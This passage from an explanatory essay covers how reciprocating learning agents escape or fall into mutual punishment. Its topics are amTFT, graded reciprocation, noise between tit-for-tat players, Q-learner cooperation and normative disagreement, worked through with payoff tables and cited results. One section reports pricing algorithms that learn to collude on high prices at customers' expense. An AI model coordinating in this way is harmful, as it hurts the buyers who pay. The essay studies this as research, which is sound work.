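The move is crude by Osgood's standards. The agent risks a full round of cooperation instead of a small part of one, and it does not announce the change. The partner also does not know k, so it cannot time its own return to match.

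The offer can also be too short. With T = 0, the agent starts punishing again after a single unanswered round. A tit-for-tat partner is still copying the agent's last defection when the offer comes. It cooperates one round later, but by then the agent is punishing again, and the two can keep cooperating in different rounds indefinitely.

A higher threshold solves this problem. If T = 3, the partner's first defection raises W to 2, and the agent cooperates for a second round, in which the tit-for-tat partner also cooperates. A permanent defector would raise W to 4 in that second round, so the punishment would have to take more than 6 points from it, and k would rise to 4. The defector would then earn 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, which still averages 7/3, and the agent would still average 2/3. The higher threshold therefore doesn't reduce the agent's long-run average against this opponent, although an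 occasional defector could now defect once without being punished.

The cost of returning to cooperation depends mainly on how often the agent does it. These are the long-run averages against a permanent defector when T = 0:

| Rounds of punishment (k) | Defector's average | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| No return | 1.00 | 1.00 |

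Each failed return loses the agent 1 point compared with continued mutual defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge that the number of failures has no limit in an endless game. Whether the attempts are worthwhile depends on the chance of success. Suppose that δ = 0.9, k = 2, and the partner will either cooperate from the first return onward or never cooperate. Success gains the agent 20 discounted points, while returning every third round forever without success loses about 3.7. The agent should keep trying only if the initial chance of success was at least 16%. If it gave up after one failure, a chance of 5% would be enough.

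Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α after each punishment, so that the punishments grow longer. If k doubled each time, starting from 2, the agent would cooperate with a permanent defector in only 6 of the first 100 rounds, instead of 34. But it would also respond more slowly to a partner that became willing to cooperate. If the partner changed in round 36, it would have to wait until round 68 for the agent to cooperate again.

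Agents can also adjust how often they punish according to whether punishment works. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, built agents that punish defectors with fines, which also cost the punisher. Each agent tracks how often its partner defects and becomes less likely to punish if past fines have not reduced the defections. Against partners that always defected, these agents fined often at first, then less over time, while a version without the adjustment kept paying for fines that had no effect.

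An amTFT agent couldn't adopt this rule unchanged. It punishes by defecting, which is also its best move against a defector, so punishing less would only expose it to more exploitation. It loses reward through its conciliatory moves instead, so the equivalent adjustment would be to make fewer of them as failures accumulate.

### Judging a partner by results

To calculate a debit, an agent has to see its partner's moves and predict their consequences. Peysakhovich and Lerer designed a second agent for games where this isn't possible. In their test game, Fishery, two agents catch fish on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish are worth 1 point. Those that swim across the lake mature on the way and are worth 3, so a cooperative agent leaves the young fish for its partner.

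The agent follows a rule that the researchers call consequentialist conditional cooperation, which uses only the agent's own rewards. It cooperates as long as its average reward so far is above a threshold, and otherwise follows its selfish policy:

threshold = (1 − λ) × R(both cooperate) + λ × R(only the agent cooperates)

R is the agent's average reward per step in each case, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is. The rule has two long-run guarantees if average rewards don't depend on where the game starts. If the partner always cooperates, both players end up with the average reward for mutual cooperation. If the partner keeps the agent's average reward below the threshold, the partner gets no more than the average reward for mutual defection.

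With the standard payoffs and λ = 0.1, the threshold is 2.7. If the partner defects in the first round and cooperates afterwards, the agent earns 0, then 5, then 5. This brings its average to 3.3, so it cooperates again in round 4. The partner has to make up for its defection by accepting two rounds of exploitation, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize".

Unlike amTFT, the rule has the agent make no conciliatory moves and wait for the partner to compensate it. Against a permanent defector, the agent cooperates only once, so its losses stop. But if two such agents both fell below their thresholds, they would earn 1 point a round from then on.

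The leniency also leaves a loophole that the guarantees don't cover. A partner that defects in slightly fewer than one round in ten keeps the agent's average just above 2.7 and earns almost 3.2 itself, more than it would get by cooperating. A long record of cooperation also makes the agent slow to react, so after 100 rounds of mutual cooperation, the partner could defect 12 times in a row before the agent responded. A smaller λ would reduce both problems, but the agent would mistake bad luck for defection more often.

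In the modified Pong, the agent that judged only by results did about as well as amTFT and needed much less computation. Its safety was −4.6 and its incentive 3.3. Peysakhovich and Lerer then changed the penalty for conceding a point from a certain loss of 2 points to a one-in-ten chance of losing 20. The expected loss was the same, so amTFT still worked, with a safety of −3.1 and an incentive of 2.5. The results-based agent, however, could not detect defection quickly enough in games of 1,000 steps. Its safety fell to −12.2 and its incentive to −5.7, so a partner scored higher by exploiting it than by cooperating with it.

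The researchers concluded that agents will need to combine both kinds of information. People combine them too, though they seem to give results more weight than they should. In an experiment that Peysakhovich and Lerer describe, one player chose between a die that usually produced a fair split of some money and a die that usually produced an unfair one. Participants reacted strongly to the roll, even though the choice of die was better evidence of what the other player intended.

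### Later versions

Researchers extending amTFT have found that detecting defection is often the weak point. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) generalised the method to other definitions of cooperation, such as those penalising unequal rewards. They found that long simulations made the debit so variable that the agent punished partners who had not defected. They therefore calculated the debit from the immediate rewards of the actual and cooperative moves, which makes it steadier but presumably misses gains that take several steps to arrive. They also made the punishment harsher by replacing the selfish policy with one that minimised the partner's reward.

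*Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to four players. In some of its games, each player can help only the next one in a circle, so players cannot directly repay whoever helped them. The agents look for a closed loop of cooperation instead. The method worked well when the agents were told how cooperative each player was being. In the version of the game with two separate pairs, safety was −0.4 points per 100 steps and the incentive was 14.5. When the agents had to detect cooperation themselves, safety fell to −13.2 and the incentive to −7.7. They still cooperated well with one another, but were almost as easy to exploit as an unconditional cooperator, whose safety was −15.2.

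The version of Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, needs less information. The original amTFT agent has to know its partner's rewards, both to train the cooperative policy and to calculate the debit. The newer agent knows only its own and estimates the partner's interests by applying its own Q function with the roles reversed, which requires the two players to have similar roles. Instead of the partner's gain, it adds up its own shortfall:

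G = max(0, previous G + shortfall)

The shortfall is the value the agent would expect from a cooperative partner, minus the value of what the partner actually did. G can't fall below zero, so a partner can't offset later defections in advance. When G passes a threshold, the agent defects for a fixed number of steps, resets G to zero and returns to cooperation.

Morri and colleagues paired this agent with a learner that used PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, two PPO learners defected on each other and earned a combined 2 points a round. An agent that always followed the new cooperative policy earned 0.7 against a PPO learner, which earned 3.7. When the agent could switch to defection and back, it and the PPO learner earned a combined 5.99 points out of a possible 6. This worked even when the agent was learning its two policies during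 the same games.

The result is encouraging for de-escalation, because the partner was a learner that would otherwise have settled into defection. However, the game was easier than the standard one because defecting on a cooperator earned 4 points instead of 5. The partner therefore lost more from a single round of punishment than it had gained by defecting.

Switching helped less in CleanUp-Lite, a grid game in which apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. Players can also zap each other out of action for five rounds. Paired with a PPO learner, the switching agent reached a total reward of 16. The version that always cooperated reached 18, and two PPO learners reached 14, though the ranges across runs overlapped. The switching agent punished mainly by zapping, and a zapped partner can't clean the river.

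## Answering with slightly more cooperation than one receives

An amTFT agent either cooperates fully or follows its selfish policy. Many conflicts allow something in between, such as lifting part of a tariff. A player that uses graded reciprocation treats cooperation as a quantity and cooperates as much as its partner did, or slightly more.

Biologists study such choices with the continuous prisoner's dilemma, in which each player makes an investment that lowers its own payoff and raises its partner's. *Effects of neighbourhood size and connectivity on spatial Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that, without additional structure, investments evolve to zero because players who invest nothing still benefit from others' investments.

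In a simple version of the game, each agent picks a cooperation level between 0 and 1 and receives twice its partner's level minus its own. Two agents that pick 1 earn 1 point each, and two that pick 0 earn nothing. If one picks 0 and the other picks 1, the first earns 2 points and the second loses 1.

Two agents that match each other exactly keep whatever level of cooperation they start with, so a pair that starts at 0 stays there. If each instead responds with its partner's last level plus 0.1, they climb from 0 to full cooperation in ten rounds and earn 5.5 points each on the way. If only one adds 0.1 and the other matches exactly, the climb takes 20 rounds. Against a permanent defector, an agent that adds 0.1 stays at 0.1 and loses 0.1 points a round.

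The partner also has a reason to cooperate more. It loses 1 point now for each unit it gives and gains 2 in the next round, which is worthwhile if δ is above 1/2. But this incentive ends at 0.9, because the agent is then already at its maximum of 1. A partner that stays at 0.9 earns 1.1 points a round, more than it would get from full cooperation, while the agent earns 0.8.

This is mild exploitation, and both players still do far better than in a feud. A smaller addition would reduce the exploitation but slow the recovery. With an addition of 0.01, the partner could gain only 0.01 points a round by holding back, but two agents would need 100 rounds to reach full cooperation.

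### Raising the stakes

*Development of cooperative relationships through increasing investment* (Roberts and Sherratt, 1998) proposed a similar strategy in evolutionary biology, known as "raise the stakes". A player starts with a minimal investment and increases it only if the partner matches it. *Monk parakeets ‘test the waters’ when forming new relationships* cites evidence for it from economic games between anonymous people and from vampire bats. Female bats that were strangers groomed each other before they began sharing food, which is a larger investment.

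The condition that the partner must match makes this strategy more cautious than always adding 0.1. One way to write it is to raise one's own level by 0.1 if the partner at least matched it, and otherwise to drop to the partner's level. The rules then compare as follows in the example:

| | Match exactly | Add 0.1 | Raise only if matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds to full cooperation with a copy of itself | Never | 10 | 10 |
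| Rounds to full cooperation with an exact matcher | Never | 20 | Never |
| Average loss per round to a permanent defector | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Most a partner can average by holding one level | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Raising cooperation only if matched removes the reward for holding at 0.9, but it fails against an exact matcher. The matcher responds one round late, when the player has already dropped back to 0, and the two then take turns cooperating at 0.1 forever. To end a feud with a slow partner, a player has to keep its offer open for longer than this rule allows.

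### Blending two policies

In games such as Coins, an agent can't simply choose a level of 0.4. It needs a policy that is 40% cooperative and a way to measure how cooperative its partner is. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, built both. They trained a cooperative policy, whose reward gave substantial weight to the partner's reward, and a defecting policy, whose reward gave it little or none. Other policies are weighted averages of these two:

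blended policy = w × cooperative policy + (1 − w) × defecting policy

At w = 0.4, the probability of each action is 40% of its probability under the cooperative policy plus 60% of its probability under the defecting one. This makes intermediate policies easy to produce, but w only ranks them by how cooperative they are. A policy with w = 0.6 is more cooperative than one with w = 0.3, though not necessarily twice as cooperative.

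The detector is a neural network that reads a sequence of game states and estimates the partner's w. Wang and colleagues trained it only on fully cooperative and fully defecting play, yet its output rose almost linearly with w for blends of the two. The agent smooths these estimates over time, adds a small "reciprocation level", and uses the result as its own w.

The agent was tested in two games. In Fruit Gathering, players collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove a player for 20 frames, so frequent firing counts as defection. In Apple-Pear, each player earns 1 point for its preferred fruit and 0.5 for the other, and loses 0.01 for each move. A cooperative player leaves the other player's preferred fruit alone.

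A pair of these agents reached full cooperation in both games, even when both started with the defecting policy. Apple-Pear took only a few episodes, partly because a selfish player also collects its preferred fruit when it is close by. The detector wrongly counts this as cooperation, and the other agent cooperates in return. Fruit Gathering took longer. This error does not occur there, and the smoothing was heavy. Each new estimate had a weight of only 2%, so the agent would need about 35 steps to move halfway towards a partner's new level.

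The researchers also paired the agent with an opponent that switched between full cooperation and full defection on a fixed schedule. The agent earned more than it would have by always cooperating, and the two players' combined reward was higher than if the agent had always defected. This suggests the agent can follow a changing partner, as long as the changes are not too fast. Because the opponent's schedule didn't depend on the agent's actions, the test couldn't show whether the agent gives a selfish partner a reason to cooperate.

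### An addition that shrinks when nobody responds

Le Gléau and colleagues tested how large the addition should be and whether it should stay fixed. Their agent calculates its next level from its own last level a, its partner's last level b and a bonus r:

next level = 0.6a + 0.4 × (b + r × (1 − b))

The bonus is a fraction r of the gap between the partner's level and full cooperation, so it shrinks to zero as the partner approaches full cooperation. In the worked example with r = 0.3, the agent responds at 0.93 to a partner that stays at 0.9. The partner earns 0.96, which is less than it would earn by cooperating fully. However, against a permanent defector, the agent settles at 0.3 and loses 0.3 points a round.

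The second version adjusts the bonus in every round, raising it if the partner gave more than the agent and lowering it if the partner gave less:

new r = max(0, r + 0.6 × (b − a))

If this agent starts at 0 with r = 0.3, it loses about 0.7 points in total to a permanent defector, and its level then fades to zero. But once the bonus is gone, two such agents at 0 would stay there. The third version therefore has a 10% chance at each step of adding 0.3 back to the bonus, so it keeps making small conciliatory moves.

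The test game, Collect, has four players in separate rooms. A player gains 2 points when anyone collects a coin of its colour, and whoever collects another player's coin loses 1. The researchers arranged the coins so that players could help each other either in two pairs or only in a circle. In the runs below, they told the agents how cooperative each player was. All figures are points per 100 steps, with safety and incentive defined as for amTFT:

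| Game | Bonus | Total reward | Safety | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Fixed | 66.7 | −6.6 | 2.1 |
| Pairs | Adjusted | 62.7 | 0.6 | 14.7 |
| Pairs | Adjusted, with random additions | 62.8 | −0.4 | 14.5 |
| Circle | Fixed | 64.5 | −6.9 | 2.9 |
| Circle | Adjusted | 61.3 | 1.3 | 13.3 |
| Circle | Adjusted, with random additions | 64.9 | 0.3 | 14.5 |

Adjusting the bonus nearly eliminated the losses to defectors and gave partners a much stronger reason to cooperate, but it slightly reduced total reward. The random additions made up for that reduction in the circle but not in the pairs. Each setting had only three runs, so the differences in total reward could be due to chance, but the differences in safety and incentive are much larger.

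To reciprocate in the circle, each agent keeps a graph of who has been helping whom and calculates the largest flow of cooperation that could leave the agent and return to it through the other players. This flow determines how much the agent gives to the next player. In the circle, selfish agents earned a total of 2.1 points per 100 steps, agents using ordinary tit-for-tat earned 5.8, and agents using the graph earned 65.3.

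The agents lost most of their protection against defectors when they had to detect cooperation themselves, which they did by comparing Q functions learned in training:

degree = max(0, (Q_help − Q_self) / (V_help − V_self))

Q_help is the value of a player's action when the reward includes the recipient's points, and Q_self is its value when the reward includes only the player's own points. V_help and V_self are the corresponding values of the state. An action therefore counts as cooperation if it is much better for a helpful player than for a selfish one.

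### Training an agent to match its partner

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used no separate cooperative and selfish policies. They trained two kinds of agent together: "innovators", which are ordinary selfish learners, and "imitators", which get an extra reward for matching an innovator's "niceness":

extra reward = −(imitator's niceness − innovator's niceness)²

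The niceness of an action is how much it raises or lowers the other player's expected future reward. A neural network estimates this from the innovator's actions and the imitator's rewards, and older actions gradually count for less. The imitator then applies the same network to its own actions with the roles reversed, so the method works only if the two players have similar roles. A simpler version replaces the network with a hand-written count, such as how many of the other player's coins a player has taken.

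In Coins, the network assigned an average niceness of −0.35 to taking the other player's coin and almost exactly zero to taking one's own. Both versions produced more cooperation than selfish learners did, but much less than amTFT did. Eccles and colleagues attributed this gap to amTFT's clarity, because a learner can easily connect its own defection with amTFT's abrupt switch of policy.

The method did better where amTFT is hard to apply. In Cleanup, a five-player river-cleaning game like CleanUp-Lite, one innovator trained with four imitators learned to lead regular cleaning trips, which several imitators joined. When the researchers trained copies of this innovator together without imitators, cleaning and total reward quickly fell, because the innovator had been cooperating in response to imitators who made it worthwhile. In Harvest, where apples stop growing if players pick an area bare,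 the groups first overharvested and then recovered as the imitators learned to match restraint.

The extra reward doesn't include an added amount like the 0.1 in the worked example. An imitator is penalized equally for being nicer or less nice than the innovator by the same amount, so it has no incentive to go first. The first cooperative moves have to come from the innovator's trial and error during training. Two imitators in a feud would be in much the same position as two exact matchers.

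### Grading the punishment

Agents can also vary their response to defection. Tang and colleagues' agents impose larger fines for more harmful actions. They measure harm with a network that learns which of the partner's possible actions would most reduce the agent's own reward. In a public goods game, where players contribute to a shared pool, the agents imposed the full fine for contributing nothing, 79% and 70% of it for two levels of partial contribution, and no fine for a full contribution.

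In Coins, a pair of these agents earned a combined 24.6 points, compared with almost zero when the network was untrained, so fining the right actions was essential. With two learning agents, reducing the number of fines when they didn't work made almost no difference, because both agents soon stopped defecting. Taking the other player's coin earned 1 point and the full fine was 1.1, so a punished defection lost points immediately, which removed much of the dilemma.

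Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, offer 20 test environments in which every action is a level of cooperation. One has six agents sharing a common resource for 200 steps, with sanctions that start mild and grow if a player keeps defecting. This follows the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's finding that lasting commons tend to use graduated sanctions. The five environments in this group also include a reciprocity term in each agent's utility, based on

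tanh(partner's current level − partner's average over the last five steps)

Because tanh levels off at 1, small improvements count for almost as much as large ones. A partner that rises 1 unit above its recent average produces a signal of 0.76, and one that rises 3 units produces 0.995. If the partner then stays at the new level, the signal fades to zero within five more steps. The term therefore favours a series of small increases over one large concession.

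Across these five environments, a hand-written tit-for-tat strategy earned a higher average reward than 12 of the 16 learning algorithms that Pant and Yu trained. It beat the algorithm of Foerster and colleagues, which takes the partner's learning into account. But the rewards in this comparison included a share of the partners' payoffs, which makes cooperation easier than in a true prisoner's dilemma.

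### How closely the agents follow Osgood's rules

These agents follow Osgood's rules on proportion well. They respond to defection by degrees, and most of them take larger steps only as their partner does. They differ in persistence. Wang and colleagues' agent keeps offering its small addition indefinitely, as Osgood advised, while Le Gléau and colleagues' agent stops and tries again at random. Eccles and colleagues' imitating agents never make an offer of their own.

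None of the agents announces a step or invites a response, and none deliberately varies where it makes its concessions. This makes Osgood's demand for unambiguous steps harder to meet. An agent that blends in 10% of a cooperative policy still acts mostly like a defector, and its partner has to detect the difference in noisy behaviour.

An agent could make the same concession easier to notice by concentrating it, for example by cooperating fully for five steps out of every fifty. Similarly, the agents in Collect choose between fully cooperative and selfish policies every five steps, and their level of cooperation sets the probability of choosing the cooperative one. Le Gléau and colleagues introduced these five-step blocks to keep behaviour stable, but the blocks may also help a partner recognise an offer.

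## How reciprocating agents become locked into mutual punishment

Two agents designed to cooperate can still end up punishing each other. One cause is noise. A move goes wrong, or the partner misreads it, and the retaliation continues long after the error. The second cause is disagreement about what counts as cooperation, which can lead each agent to punish moves the other considers fair.

### Noise between two tit-for-tat players

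Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake. In the next round, the other player copies the defection, while the player who made the mistake copies the other's earlier cooperation. From then on they take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Agents built on language models can fall into the same alternating retaliation.

Only another error can end the alternation. If the player whose turn it is to defect cooperates by mistake, both go back to cooperating. If the player whose turn it is to cooperate defects by mistake, both defect until a mistaken cooperation starts the alternation again.

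If every move has the same small chance of going wrong, two tit-for-tat players eventually spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes. Tit-for-tat leads from each outcome to exactly one intended outcome (CC to CC, CD to DC, DC to CD and DD to DD), and errors move the game into each outcome as often as out of it. An equal division therefore stays equal, and no other division is stable. Each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round.

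The error rate affects only how quickly this happens. If two players start by cooperating and each move goes wrong with probability ε, the chance that a given player cooperates t rounds later is

1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − 2ε)ᵗ

When two tit-for-tat players each make the wrong move 1% of the time, the chance that each one will cooperate in a given round falls to 75% after 34 rounds and 57% after 100. With a 0.1% error rate, the same decline takes about ten times as long. In a long enough game, they do no better than two players who choose their moves by coin toss.

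### The same error between two amTFT agents

An amTFT agent returns to cooperation after a fixed number of rounds, so one might expect a pair of them to recover. With two rounds of punishment (k = 2) and no tolerance threshold (T = 0), they don't:

| Round | Agent A | Agent B | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D (by mistake) | C | B records a debit of 2 and will punish in rounds 2 and 3 |
| 2 | C | D | A records a debit of 2 and will punish in rounds 3 and 4 |
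| 3 | D | D | Both are punishing, so neither records a debit |
| 4 | D | C | B records a debit of 2 and will punish in rounds 5 and 6 |
| 5 | C | D | A records a debit of 2 and will punish in rounds 6 and 7 |
| 6 | D | D | Both are punishing, so neither records a debit |
| 7 | D | C | The same as round 4 |

Each agent earns 5, 0 and 1 in some order every three rounds, an average of 2. That is less than the 2.5 that two tit-for-tat players average by taking turns.

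Two details of Lerer and Peysakhovich's published algorithm cause the loop. An agent adds up debits only during its own cooperative phase, so round 3 has no consequences. It also compares the partner's move with what a cooperative player would have done, even if the agent itself has just defected, so in round 2 agent A treats B's punishment as a new offence.

A partner that knew B's plan would defect in rounds 2 and 3 and cooperate in round 4, ending the feud. This is the ideal partner in Lerer and Peysakhovich's theorem, but a second amTFT agent does not behave this way because it cannot know that B has started a punishment or when the punishment will end.

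Further errors rarely end the loop. Either agent can start it with a single mistake, but it ends only if the agent that is punishing alone cooperates by mistake in its last round of punishment. That opportunity comes once every three rounds. With a 1% error rate, the pair spends about six rounds in seven in the loop and averages 2.15, slightly less than two tit-for-tat players.

A threshold delays the problem. With T = 3, A's first slip raises B's total to 2, and both agents keep cooperating. But B resets the total only after punishing, so the first slip still counts if A slips again hundreds of rounds later. The second slip raises the total to 4, and B punishes for four rounds (if α is 1.5, as before). A cooperates for the first two of these rounds, passes its own threshold and then punishes for four rounds. The pair enters a six-round loop that again averages 2.

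Cooperation resumes if B had also slipped once in the meantime. A then passes its threshold after one round of B's punishment instead of two, so the two punishments end only one round apart, which B tolerates. Letting old debits fade would stop isolated slips from adding up, although a patient defector could then space out its defections to avoid punishment.

In Coins, two amTFT agents scored almost as well as two unconditional cooperators, so they can't have spent much of those games locked in mutual punishment. The risk is greater where errors are common or the debits are hard to estimate.

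### Generosity, contrition and win-stay lose-shift

Game theorists have known about this weakness of tit-for-tat for decades. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared three remedies: making a reciprocating strategy more generous, making it contrite, and replacing it with win-stay lose-shift.

A generous tit-for-tat player forgives some defections at random. If it forgives a third of them, each defection leads to another with probability 2/3, so a single slip leads to an average of three defections, counting the slip, before cooperation resumes. The player doesn't need to know who made the mistake. It can also end mutual defection, because it occasionally makes a conciliatory move without announcing it.

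The limit on generosity comes from the partner's incentives. A single defection gains the partner 2 points and loses it 3 in the next round, unless the player forgives it. If the player forgives with probability g, defecting doesn't pay as long as

2 ≤ 3 × (1 − g)

The share of defections forgiven, g, can be at most 1/3. The website Frozen Evolution describes a version that forgives 30% of defections, just under the limit. If players discount future points with δ = 0.9, punishment counts for less and the limit falls to about 26%.

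Even at the limit, a generous player scores poorly against one who never cooperates. The permanent defector averages 7/3 points a round and the generous player 2/3, the same averages as when the defector faces an amTFT agent that punishes for two rounds. Discover magazine reported a related problem from Nowak and Sigmund's work on how forgiveness evolves. Generous players could become established only with help from harsher players, who later disappeared.

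A contrite tit-for-tat player accepts punishment for its own mistakes. It defects only if it is in good standing and its partner is not. A player loses good standing by defecting without justification and regains it by cooperating. After an accidental defection, the contrite player therefore cooperates while its partner retaliates once, and both then cooperate again. A permanent defector can exploit the contrite player only in the first round.

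Contrition works only if both players agree about who was at fault. Suppose both cooperate, but B sees A's move as a defection. B retaliates, believing this is justified. A thinks B defected for no reason and retaliates, and the two then take turns defecting, as ordinary tit-for-tat players would. Such disagreements are likely to be common in games where moves aren't labelled as cooperation or defection.

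Designers could make amTFT contrite by having each agent calculate debits for its own moves as well. An agent that had just gained 2 points through a slip would then expect two rounds of punishment and not count them as offences. In the example above, A would cooperate in rounds 2 and 3, and both agents would cooperate from round 4.

Two players using win-stay lose-shift can recover from an accidental defection without tracking who was at fault. The player who defected earns 5 and defects again, while the other earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch to cooperation, so the pair recovers after two bad rounds, including the one with the accident. Nowak and Sigmund counted this as one of the rule's two important advantages over tit-for-tat, but a permanent defector can exploit the rule every second round.

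The next table compares the strategies at the standard payoffs. The first column of numbers assumes 1% errors, and the other two assume none. The last column shows whether a player and a tit-for-tat partner return to cooperation after one slip, without a second slip.

| Strategy | Average with a copy of itself | Average against a permanent defector | Defector's average | Recovers with tit-for-tat |
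|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | No |
| amTFT (k = 2, T = 0) | 2.15 | 0.67 | 2.33 | No |
| Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3) | 2.97 | 0.67 | 2.33 | Yes |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Only from its own slip |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.95 | 0.50 | 3.00 | No |

All three remedies work almost perfectly when both players use the same one, so they differ in how they treat other partners. Win-stay lose-shift and tit-for-tat fall into a three-round cycle that averages 2, the same as two amTFT agents. A contrite player can't repair a slip by a tit-for-tat partner, because the partner answers even a justified punishment with another defection.

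Wu and Axelrod also found that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective with players that had not adapted to noise, while contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation even more effectively with players that had. This favours some generosity in an agent that will meet strangers, because generosity doesn't require the partner to keep the same record of who was at fault.

### Learning to leave mutual defection

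Some learning agents learn to escape mutual defection without a designer programming them to do so. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) studies Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. Here the state is the outcome of the previous round. After each round, the agent moves its estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Most of the time it chooses the action with the highest estimate.

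Bertrand and colleagues proved that two such agents can move from permanent defection to win-stay lose-shift. In their experiments, mutual cooperation paid 3.6, mutual defection 2, defecting on a cooperator 3.8 and being exploited 1.8, with a discount factor of 0.6. Without random exploration, the agents go through three stages:

1. Both agents defect, and their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards 5, the value of defecting forever. If their initial estimate for cooperating in that state is higher than 5, they eventually try it.
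2. They now cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two. Their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards 6.5.
3. If their initial estimate for continuing to cooperate is between 6.5 and 9, they eventually switch to it. They have then learned win-stay lose-shift, and they keep cooperating.

The agents therefore need optimistic starting values, because they never try cooperating unless they expect more from it than their experience so far has given them. With a little exploration, the result still holds with high probability, but agents that explored 20% of the time did not learn to cooperate.

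The proof also assumes that both agents use the same table. Unless one of them explores, they always make the same move, so they first try cooperation at the same time. Neither has to cooperate while the other is still defecting, which is the hardest part of ending a real feud.

The payoffs helped as well. Win-stay lose-shift can be a stable result only if

δ > (gain from defecting on a cooperator) / (loss from one round of mutual defection)

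In the experiments, the right-hand side was 0.2/1.6, or 0.125. At the standard payoffs it is 2/2, or 1, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough. This matches the earlier finding that a partner does better by always defecting against win-stay lose-shift.

Agents with separate tables can also learn to cooperate, but they may not keep cooperating. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, studied pairs that never stop exploring or learning. These agents keep moving between strategies, so the researchers measured the share of time they spent in each. They predicted which strategy would dominate from the gap between the estimated values of the best and second-best actions, because random fluctuations can easily reverse a small gap. The prediction was good at distinguishing settings where cooperation dominated from those where defection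 did. Feuds between such agents will end and recur, so designers can at best lengthen the periods of cooperation.

### Price wars between learning algorithms

Economists have studied a similar recovery in pricing algorithms. Two sellers earn more if both keep prices high, but each can gain for a while by undercutting the other. Keeping prices high is therefore cooperation between the sellers, although customers pay more.

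In a 2020 study, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learning agents in such a market, and the agents learned to charge high prices. When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to their earlier prices. This looked like a learned strategy of punishment followed by forgiveness.

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which a Q-learning algorithm learned to punish a price cut for one period and then return to cooperation. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a more gradual scheme. After a deviation, the firms drop to the competitive price and then raise prices one step at a time, starting over if either deviates again. GRIT also uses small steps, but here both firms move together, so neither has to take the first step alone.

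Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a newer kind of algorithm that can set any price, whereas the earlier agents chose from a short list. In 36% of simulations, the algorithms learned punishments that made one-period deviations unprofitable. They could reach high prices within 50,000 periods, which is still a very long time for any conflict that does harm in each period.

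There is now strong evidence against reading the original pattern as forgiveness. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of agents in Calvano and colleagues' market and reproduced the price war. After a forced cut, prices returned to their earlier pattern in 98% of pairs, taking about five periods on average. They then switched off learning and tested whether the agents were following a rule of punishment and forgiveness.

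When the researchers forced an agent to raise its price, which is a cooperative move, its partner usually responded with the same price cut. In 89% of pairs, every possible combination of prices led back to the same pattern, so the agents would have returned to it after any disturbance. Even pairs with random tables returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, though more slowly.

The agents did much worse with unfamiliar partners. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price a monopolist would charge, pairs that had trained together scored 0.67, while agents from different pairs scored 0.13. When matched with a grim trigger player that started by cooperating, 77% of the agents undercut it within four periods, setting off permanent punishment.

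The punishments also did not remove the incentive to defect. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but an agent that planned its deviations optimally would have earned 17.5% more on average. The agents kept prices high because they had stopped exploring and never discovered this more profitable strategy.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested only simple, table-based agents in one market, so more sophisticated agents might learn real forgiveness. But their results show that a pair's return to cooperation is weak evidence that either agent can de-escalate. A better test is to pair an agent with an unfamiliar one, as Lerer and Peysakhovich did, and check whether it responds differently to concessions and attacks.

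### Disagreement about what counts as cooperation

The remedies for noise assume that the players know which form of cooperation they are trying to restore. The prisoner's dilemma and Coins have one obvious way to cooperate, but many real conflicts have several, and each side prefers a different one. Two countries may both want to end a trade war but disagree about whose tariffs should fall further.

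In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny and colleagues studied what happens when separately trained agents have different standards for choosing among such agreements. They represented each standard by a welfare function, which scores an outcome based on both players' payoffs. They gave the example of two companies that each train a system to negotiate for them and deploy it without first agreeing on a standard.

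Their simplest game is a repeated, asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers:

| | Second player chooses Bach | Second player chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First player chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First player chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A utilitarian welfare function adds the payoffs, so Bach scores higher (5 against 4). An egalitarian one uses only the worse-off player's payoff, so Stravinsky scores higher (2 against 1). The Nash welfare function multiplies the payoffs, so a shared coin toss scores highest, with average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. All three functions are impartial, meaning that swapping the players' names would not change the score.

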